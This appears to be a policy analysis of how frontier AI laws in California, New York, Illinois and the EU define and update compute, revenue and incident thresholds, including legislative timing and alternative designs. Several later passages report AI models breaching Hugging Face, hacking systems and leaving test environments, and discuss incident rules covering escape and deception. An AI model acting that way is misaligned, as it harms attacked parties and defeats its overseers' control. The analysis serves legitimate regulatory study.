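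The form told people not to send confidential information and warned that the department might publish every response under the sender's name. This is normal for a public consultation, but it means a developer could not use the form to tell the department that its strongest unreleased model was trained with only 6 × 10^25 operations. Confidential information about frontier models goes to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The Office may pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", which could include the department. That permission doesn't cover the quarterly summaries of internal risk, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. The department could argue that it has such a need, but otherwise it will have to judge where the frontier lies mostly from what companies choose to publish.

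### Following the frontier or following the danger

The department's goals concern the frontier, which moves upwards as developers train larger models. Suppose that in 2029 the best models are trained with 10^28 operations, and an older model trained with 2 × 10^26 can still help an amateur make a nerve agent. The older model would no longer be at the frontier, so the department might recommend raising the threshold to 10^27 to meet its goal for "frontier model". If the legislature agreed, a company whose largest model was the older one would no longer have to produce transparency or incident reports, although its model would be as dangerous as before.

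The department could decline to recommend this, since SB 53 has it consider "whether and how" to update the definitions, and the law's general purposes include alerting the public to serious risks. But the legislature's findings mostly support recommending it. In them, the legislature calls for legislation that tracks the frontier and warns of harm from "the very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier.

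In a separate finding, the legislature concedes that this may not be enough, since smaller or less advanced developers may one day pose catastrophic risk and a new law may then be needed. SB 53 does not assign any official to tell the legislature when that happens. The department's evidence review might reveal it, but the department's recommendations concern definitions meant to exclude such companies.

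The July 2025 draft of the law required the Attorney General to report promptly to the legislature on finding that less well-resourced developers, or developers significantly behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The report had to include a proposal for managing that risk. The final law keeps the prediction that such developers might create this risk but drops the reporting duty.

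### Definitions outside California's review

The yearly review doesn't cover the terms "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". The department therefore has no duty to ask whether 50 casualties is the right number, whether the harm should have to come from a single incident, or whether a developer should report stolen weights before anyone is hurt. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a note by the law firm Skadden, describes the department's job as recommending updates "to the law", which is much broader than its actual duty.

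There is a fair argument for leaving the harm threshold to legislators. The amount of computing needed to produce a dangerous model changes with technology, but the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe is a moral and political choice, which legislators are better placed to make than a department of IT specialists.

The argument works for the number 50 but not for everything else in the definition. Whether a model can carry out a listed crime without supervision is a technical question, and so is whether it conducts an attack or merely assists one. Even the dollar figure's real value changes without a decision by the legislature, because SB 53 does not adjust it for inflation.

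The argument is weakest for incidents. The incident definition covers models' escape, deception and the theft of their weights, and developers learned a good deal about these in 2026. The legislature had also narrowed the definition late in the drafting. According to the committee's analysis of the July 2025 text, a developer would have had to report any unauthorised access to its weights, any loss of control that damaged property, and deception of the developer even without proof of "materially increased catastrophic risk". By September, the first two were reportable only if they caused death or injury, and deception only with that proof.

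SB 53 contains a second definition of a critical safety incident, in the chapter that protects employees. There, theft of model weights counts if it causes property damage, and the model need not be a frontier model. This definition only affects which employees the chapter protects, since the chapter covers staff responsible for the risk of such incidents. The difference between the definitions may be accidental. The yearly review would not necessarily catch it, because the review covers neither definition.

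Other officials can offer advice. The Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, recommends wider incident reporting in its report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. But the agency wrote that report after a summer of attacks, with a panel of experts convened by the governor, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to produce another like it.

The Office of Emergency Services can affect the incident threshold only through its power to accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's. If Congress or a federal agency adopted a standard that covered every loss of control, a developer that chose to follow it would have to report more, but the Office could not require a developer to do so.

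### How a provisional figure became a fixed one

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 figure into American policy as a stopgap. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but this threshold was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions to replace it. The Secretary was to update those conditions regularly. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

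By then California's SB 1047 had borrowed the number, according to a comparison of the two texts on Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. SB 1047 also kept the idea of regular updates. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations every year from 2027, updating one compute threshold for new models and another for fine-tuned ones. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. Its members would have included an expert in AI safety, an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and someone from the open-source community. Members could not have held a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

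SB 1047 also differed in requiring the updated thresholds to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, whether or not they were at the frontier. In the nerve agent example, this would have given the agency a reason to keep the older model covered.

However, the agency could change only the amount of compute, not the separate requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have risen only with inflation. At Heim and Koessler's estimated price, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million. Because a model had to pass both tests, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have covered any more models at that price. The agency had more room on fine-tuning, where the compute threshold started at 3 × 10^25 operations and the cost test was $10 million, enough for about 1.4 × 10^25 operations at the same price.

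In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous. He wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Updating the compute threshold every year would not have met his objection to using size as the measure. Still, the bill he vetoed gave officials more power to update its thresholds than the law he signed a year later.

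The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have come closer to what he asked for. Each year from 2027, the Attorney General could have redefined "large developer" by regulation, and the committee understood this to include replacing compute with a measure of capabilities or money. If the Attorney General did nothing, the 10^26 definition would have stayed in force. The power did not extend to the harm threshold, and covering developers that were poorer or well behind the frontier would still have required a new law.

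Senator Wiener told the committee in July that the Attorney General's proposed power to change the thresholds followed the California Report, which had urged policymakers to provide ways to update the numbers and also to "change the metrics altogether". By September the legislature had removed that power and given the Department of Technology an advisory role instead. The committee lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The five factors that the Attorney General would have had to weigh now apply to the department almost unchanged, although they were written for an official whose decisions would have had legal force.

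There were better reasons for the change than the one on record. The Attorney General also sues companies under SB 53, so letting the same office decide whom the law covers would give it a good deal of power. Companies could also rely more on a definition that only the legislature can change. SB 1047 had addressed the first concern by having one body write the regulations, another approve them and a third bring the lawsuits. The legislature could have adopted a smaller version of that arrangement, but it kept the decision for itself.

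### New York and Illinois

New York's regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, must publish a report every year from 1 January 2028. According to the New York State Senate's text, the report must include "recommended updates to this article, if any". The office could therefore advise the legislature to change any definition in the Act, for example by lowering the casualty figure or removing the injury condition for stolen weights. Its reports start a year later than those of California's department, and the Act gives it no list of goals or factors to guide it.

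The office can also adopt rules to implement the Act. A rule could explain what "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques" means, or give examples of a single incident. It almost certainly couldn't replace 10^26 with 10^25, because an agency's rules can't contradict the statute that authorises them. The Act also applies only to frontier models, so a rule requiring reports on smaller models would probably be invalid.

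The next sentence of the Act may matter more. Under it, the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The examples, which are not exhaustive, include information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office. The office could try to require large developers to report every quarter how often their agents had left a test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt. Developers would then have to report many events that the definition of a critical safety incident leaves out, even though the definition itself would stay the same.

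The office has a good argument that permission to "consider" a requirement includes permission to impose one. The sentence appears under the heading "Rulemaking authority", directly after a general power to make rules, and would do almost nothing if it did not let the office impose requirements. A developer could dispute this, but might have more success arguing that the legislature deliberately chose a narrow list of incidents and that the office cannot undo that choice by calling its list something else. A court would have to decide how broadly to read the word "additional".

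The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers SB 315 in consultation with the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*, a summary written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the agency will issue guidance and prepare yearly reports. Guidance can explain a definition, but it doesn't ordinarily change a number in a statute.

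The three states share their main definitions only because legislators copied the same words, and a change in one state would not automatically apply in the others. If California adopted a capability test in 2028, New York and Illinois would still use 10^26 alone until their own legislatures acted. A developer could then be covered in one state and not in the other two. Legislators who value a common standard will have a reason to keep the current numbers, even when their own reviewers recommend changing them.

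### The European Commission's power

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act directs the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under authority granted by the EU's legislators. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the new figure becomes law without a vote on a new statute. The Commission has this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.

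The Commission can also update the criteria it uses to designate individual models below the threshold. These include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the cost and energy use of training, test results and the number of users. The Commission can therefore respond to a capable model trained with little compute by designating that model or by lowering the threshold for all models.

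Article 51 sets no date for reviewing the threshold, so the Commission can wait as long as it believes no change is necessary. The threshold was still the original 10^25 when the duties began to apply in August 2025. By then it covered more than thirty models, and a Commission worried about paperwork might be more inclined to raise it than to lower it.

The power doesn't cover the Act's definitions of systemic risk and serious incident. Changing those would require new legislation, as it would in the American states.

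The table includes the abandoned American provisions, since they show what legislators and presidents were once willing to delegate.

| Law or draft | Who reviews | How often | Thresholds within reach | Change or advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Department of Technology | Yearly, first report due 1 January 2027 | The three coverage definitions | Advise |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports from 1 January 2028; rules at any time | Reports: the whole Act. Rules: how the Act applies, and additional reporting | Advise on definitions; may be able to add reporting duties |
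| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Yearly reports | Guidance on the law | Explain and report |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | When necessary, with no set date | The 10^25 threshold and the criteria for designating models | Change, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General | Yearly from 2027 | The definition of a large developer | Change, but not to add smaller or less advanced developers |
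| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Government Operations Agency, with the Board of Frontier Models | Yearly from 2027 | Two compute thresholds | Change |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Secretary of Commerce | Regularly, as needed | The 10^26 threshold | Change |

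## Whether periodic review can keep pace

A recommendation from California's Department of Technology has no effect until the legislature acts on it, so any change depends on the legislative calendar. The dates in the statute suggest a slower process than the one Tran (2025) describes in *Governing Frontier AI*, a feedback loop that lets the law "adapt promptly" instead of lagging behind technology as earlier rules did.

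### From a discovery to a binding rule

Suppose researchers show on 1 December 2026 that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can help a novice make a nerve agent. The department has just enough time to include this finding in the report due on 1 January 2027. Legislators introduce a bill to lower the threshold and pass it in September, and the governor signs it that autumn. According to the California Secretary of State's *Bill Chapters*, a statute from a regular session takes effect on 1 January of the following year unless it names a later date. The new threshold therefore binds companies from 1 January 2028, 13 months after the discovery.

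If the researchers publish on 1 February 2027 instead, they miss the first report, and their finding goes into the one due in January 2028. The bill passes that year, and the new threshold applies from 1 January 2029. Publishing two months later has lengthened the delay to 23 months.

Both figures assume that legislators accept the recommendation the first time they see it, so the delay could be longer. It could also be shorter, because the report is due "on or before" 1 January under SB 53. The department could send it early, in March for example, and legislators can write a bill without waiting for a report.

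Passing a bill earlier in the year doesn't necessarily bring it into force sooner. Under California's *Government Code section 9600*, an ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day period that starts on enactment. A bill signed in February 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, the same day as one signed that September.

### Urgency statutes

Legislators can avoid that wait by passing an urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house and takes effect once the governor has signed it and the Secretary of State has filed it. If they passed one by the end of April 2027, the December discovery would lead to a binding rule in about five months. For the February discovery, an urgency statute passed by the end of April 2028 would cut the delay from 23 months to 15, most of which would be spent waiting for the next report.

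The state constitution also limits what an urgency statute can do. Capitol Weekly's *Urgency clause bills in the California Legislature* quotes the rule that one may not "change the salary, term, or duties of any office". Lowering the 10^26 threshold to 10^25 or removing the injury condition from the incident definition looks safe, because either would change what companies must do. But a bill that let the Department of Technology rewrite the thresholds itself might change the duties of an office, depending on how a court reads the rule. If it did, the legislature could still change a threshold within weeks, but it would need an ordinary statute to give the department the power to change thresholds.

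### How far the compute threshold drifts

Developers keep finding better ways to train models, so reaching a given level of performance takes fewer operations each year. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

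If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a capability that took 10^26 operations takes

10^26 / *r*^*t*

The table applies this to California's two delays. The sixfold row is slightly beyond the fast end of the interval and shows what would happen if progress has sped up since 2023.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 13 months | After 23 months |
|---|---|---|
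| 1.8-fold | 5.3 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1.4 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

At the middle rate, by the time California responded to the February discovery, a developer could match a model that had been exactly at California's threshold with about an eighth of the compute. The new model would still be just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. At the sixfold rate, it would use only a third of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold.

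The drift began well before SB 53, since the 10^26 figure dates from October 2023. At a threefold annual rate, performance that would have required 10^26 operations then would require about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026, or about 1.5 × 10^25 at the slow end of the interval. This comparison is partly hypothetical, because nobody had trained a model that large in 2023 and the figure was chosen with future models in mind.

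All these numbers are rough. They are based on how well models predict text in two standard collections, which is very different from whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The data also end before reinforcement learning took up a large share of training. The compute needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall faster than the compute needed for text prediction, or the ability might appear only in very large models for many years. Singer and Phillips-Robins expected efficiency gains to put riskier models below 10^26 but gave no rate.

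### Drift in the other direction

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, five times California's threshold, fourfold annual growth would bring the largest run 23 months later to about 7 × 10^27, or 70 times the threshold. A model just over the threshold would then be far behind the frontier, but its developer would still owe the same transparency report.

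Growth may not stay that fast, and GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 without assuming anything extraordinary, and most of those models would be far behind the best of their time.

Over time, a fixed compute threshold becomes too low to single out frontier models and too high to cover all models that reach a given level of danger. Raising it to 10^27 operations would exempt developers of older models, but it would also miss more of the dangerous models that were trained efficiently. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover more of those models but overload officials with reports about ordinary products. A yearly review that can recommend a better number will not remove this trade-off, even if it is always on time.

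Model capabilities are changing as well as compute. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that this length was doubling roughly every four months. METR's January estimate of the doubling time, for the period since 2024, was 89 days. At the four-month rate, task length would grow eightfold between yearly reviews and about 54-fold in 23 months.

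That last figure is an extrapolation that nobody can currently check. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that level. The trend might have slowed since then without the data showing it. Still, an agent that works alone for a week has far more chances to leave a test environment than one that works for an hour, so even a few more doublings in task length would matter for the incident definition.

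### The reforms of 2026

California's law faced its first serious test less than seven months after it took effect. The events that followed can be compared with the scheduled review.

| Date | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | 5 |
| Late August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | About 36 |
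| 18 September | Newsom orders a plan for stronger laws | 64 |
| 16 November | The Government Operations Agency's report recommends wider incident reporting | 123 |
| 7 December | Legislators return and can introduce bills | 144 |
| 1 January 2027 | The Department of Technology's first review is due | 169 |

Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that Newsom asked in his order for recommendations to update the definition of critical safety incidents to include losses of control "such as the Hugging Face attack". The order's recitals, published by the State of California, also cite apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. The order gave its experts two months, and they finished in 59 days.

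The legislators who wrote the state laws did not expect legislation to keep up. On 4 September Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying that advances in AI are "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". They presented the pact as an addition to legislation. Five days later, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Wiener considered the gap in California's law a mistake.

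At a hearing in late October, legislators questioned AI executives and called for "comprehensive" safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

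When such a bill would take effect depends on how legislators pass it. With a two-thirds vote and an urgency clause, it could take effect immediately. If it passed by simple majority in a special session that adjourned on 23 December, it would take effect on the 91st day afterwards, 24 March 2027. If it passed by simple majority in the regular session, it would take effect in January 2028. By that last route, a bill rushed through in December would take effect no earlier than one based on the January review.

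### Events and calendars

The scheduled yearly review played no visible part in this. It couldn't have done much, because its first report wasn't due yet and it doesn't cover the incident definition. If it had covered incidents, the ordinary process would have produced a new definition in January 2028, more than 17 months after the breach.

Events can also change who supports a revision. OpenAI went from lobbying against SB 53 in 2025 to asking for a stronger version. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes this as more a change of emphasis than a reversal, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for state rules to match federal and international ones and did not name SB 53. Either way, a yearly report from an IT department probably would not have caused the change.

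On this evidence, public events lead to proposed definitions much faster than scheduled reviews do. It is still unclear whether they also lead to laws faster, because nobody had enacted the November recommendations by the end of that month.

Relying on events conflicts with the reason legislators chose standing duties, which was to avoid waiting for proof of danger. If officials revise the definitions only after something goes wrong, the scope of those duties still depends on an incident. Somebody also has to notice the incident and announce it. The breaches by Anthropic's models began in April but could not influence public debate until the company disclosed them at the end of July.

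Some kinds of drift never produce an event that would prompt a hearing. A threefold fall in the compute needed for a capability, for example, happens gradually, through hundreds of small improvements. The November recommendations fit this pattern. CalMatters' list includes disclosure of the compute that companies use to automate AI development, but no change to the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds or to the words "single incident".

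Periodic review is better suited to that kind of drift, provided that someone has to act on the findings. The State of California's register lists 13 reports, one due every 1 January from 2027 to 2039, but the legislature does not have to act on any of them.

It could also combine the two methods. UA.News reports that the November proposals would require the Office of Emergency Services to investigate every emergency shutdown, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Legislators could attach a similar duty to the definitions by requiring a report within 60 days of any incident that officials judged serious but the law did not cover. Newsom's experts have shown that 60 days is enough. On 10 August, the Office judged the July attack to be below the threshold, so a report would have been due by 9 October.

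### Two older thresholds

Fixed reporting thresholds existed in American law long before frontier AI models. Since the early 1970s, regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 have required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the federal government. The Treasury left that figure unchanged for more than half a century. Consumer prices rose nearly eightfold in that time, so a threshold with the same purchasing power would be about $77,000. Banks have therefore had to report many ordinary transactions that would have been too small to report when the rule began.

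Congress took a different approach to mergers. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify federal officials before large acquisitions, and for 24 years its main size threshold was $15 million. In 2000 Congress raised it to $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments, starting in 2005, in line with gross national product. The formula is simply

new threshold = $50 million × (latest national product / national product in the base year)

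By 2025 the figure had reached $126.4 million, without any legislator having to vote on it.

Like the cash threshold, SB 53's dollar figures lose value with inflation. At 3% inflation, $500 million in revenue would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so the law would slowly reach smaller companies. This problem is mild and easy to fix. The compute threshold also resembles the cash threshold, because as training runs grow, it covers more and more models that nobody had in mind when it was set.

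Neither precedent offers much guidance on efficiency gains. Each computing operation yields more capability every year, and dollar thresholds have no equivalent problem. The merger formula has a related weakness because it updates the threshold without any check on whether size is still the right measure. Critics of antitrust enforcement have long complained that large technology companies buy promising young rivals in deals too small to report. Raising the threshold each year to match economic growth makes that gap slightly wider.

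### Letting an agency change the definitions

Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency a narrow power to refine incident reporting by rule, so that it can change the list of events as officials learn more. An agency with this power could have proposed a new incident definition on 1 September 2026, taken comments for 45 days, and probably adopted it by the end of the year.

Agencies may not use their power to change a threshold, or may use it to loosen the law. The European Commission, for example, had not used its power over the compute threshold by the time the duties began in August 2025. An agency can also raise a threshold after a year of quiet lobbying, in a process that few people watch, whereas a legislature at least votes in public.

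A one-way power would deal with the worst of this. The agency could add kinds of incident or lower a coverage threshold by rule, but only the legislature could remove one or raise the threshold. Companies would object, correctly, that the agency could only add to their duties, though they could still ask legislators for relief. The power makes most sense for incidents, where including too much would lead to some unnecessary short reports. It is harder to justify for the revenue threshold, where a rule could bring a young company under all the duties within a few months.

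### Automatic indexing

Legislators could now apply the merger formula to both of SB 53's dollar thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 federal proposal already adjusts its revenue threshold for inflation. The only serious objection is that raising the damage threshold with prices would exclude some harms the law now covers, and legislators might prefer the law to become stricter over time.

Indexing compute is far harder, because no official body publishes a measure of training efficiency. The government calculates national product from data that merging companies can't influence, whereas most of the data on training efficiency belongs to the developers the law regulates. Independent estimates are also very uncertain. If California had indexed its 10^26 threshold to Epoch AI and MIT's estimate of efficiency gains for four years, it would have fallen to about 9 × 10^24 at the slow end of their interval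 and 1.3 × 10^23 at the fast end. The lower figure is close to the EU's rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models, so a law meant for a few companies would cover a large part of the industry.

An index tied to the growth of the largest training runs would instead raise the threshold, to 2.6 × 10^28 after four years if those runs grow fourfold a year. Legislators would have to choose between indices that end up thousands of times apart. That choice depends on what they think the law is for, and adopting a formula would obscure that dispute without settling it.

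### Thresholds relative to the frontier

A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This rule would never need updating as training runs grew, and it fits the goals that SB 53 sets for the yearly review.

After 23 months of fourfold growth at the frontier, the threshold would be about 7 × 10^26 operations, and the law would no longer cover the nerve-agent model in the earlier example, which was trained with 2 × 10^26. Legislators could prevent this by keeping any model that has qualified covered for as long as its developer offers or uses it. The law would still miss a new model that reached the same ability with less compute.

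Developers would also find it hard to know whether the law covered them. A company planning a run of 10^26 operations would need to know the size of its rivals' largest runs, which they often keep secret, and a rival's announcement could change the company's status halfway through training. The state could publish the figure every January, based on confidential reports from developers, and fix it for the year, but SB 53 doesn't require those reports.

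### Several criteria together

Every measure misses something, so a law could use several and cover any model that meets at least one test. SB 1047 instead required a model to meet both its compute and cost tests, so the second test could only narrow the law's coverage.

Take some invented error rates. A compute threshold misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly includes 10% of harmless ones. A capability test misses 20% and wrongly includes 15%. If the errors are independent, covering a model that meets either test leaves

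0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

or 6% of dangerous models uncovered. It also covers

1 − (0.9 × 0.85) = 0.235

or nearly a quarter of harmless ones. In reality the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that nobody suspects is less likely to get a careful test.

A capability test comes closest to solving the efficiency problem, because it measures the danger directly. But a developer can't know the result before training, and the state needs someone to run the test. In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, a law for certifying independent verification organisations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under the November proposals, licensed organisations would test models throughout training and give regulators their unredacted findings.

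Those proposals are aimed at major developers, most of which the compute and revenue thresholds already cover. A small company with an efficient model would need a reason to test it, and if the duty to test applies only above a threshold, the capability criterion would not apply to that company. The state could require a short, cheap screening test for every new general-purpose model above, say, 10^24 operations, and apply the full duties only to models that did badly. Even a cheap test would put some burden on companies that the legislature deliberately spared.

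Auditors' independence would be another worry. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the laboratories so that they get more work, CalMatters reported. The expert panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. Independence would matter even more if a test result decided whether a company was covered.

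### Expiry dates

A threshold could lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed it. This would force legislators to reconsider a number they might otherwise leave alone for half a century. Ziosi and her co-authors warn that early choices, such as which companies to cover, will shape California's approach for years.

If the definition of "frontier model" expired unless renewed, opponents of SB 53 could also undo the law by delaying renewal, without needing a majority to repeal it. Every duty that depends on the definition would stop applying as soon as it lapsed, whether or not models had become safer.

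The law could reverse the default, so that on the expiry date the threshold falls automatically from 10^26 to 10^25 unless the legislature has voted for another figure that year. The companies with the most to lose from inaction would have a reason to bring legislators their evidence, and a deadlock would leave more models covered instead of none. Legislators would have to choose the default years in advance, so it could easily be wrong. But the current figure is also a guess from years ago, and nothing obliges legislators to review it.
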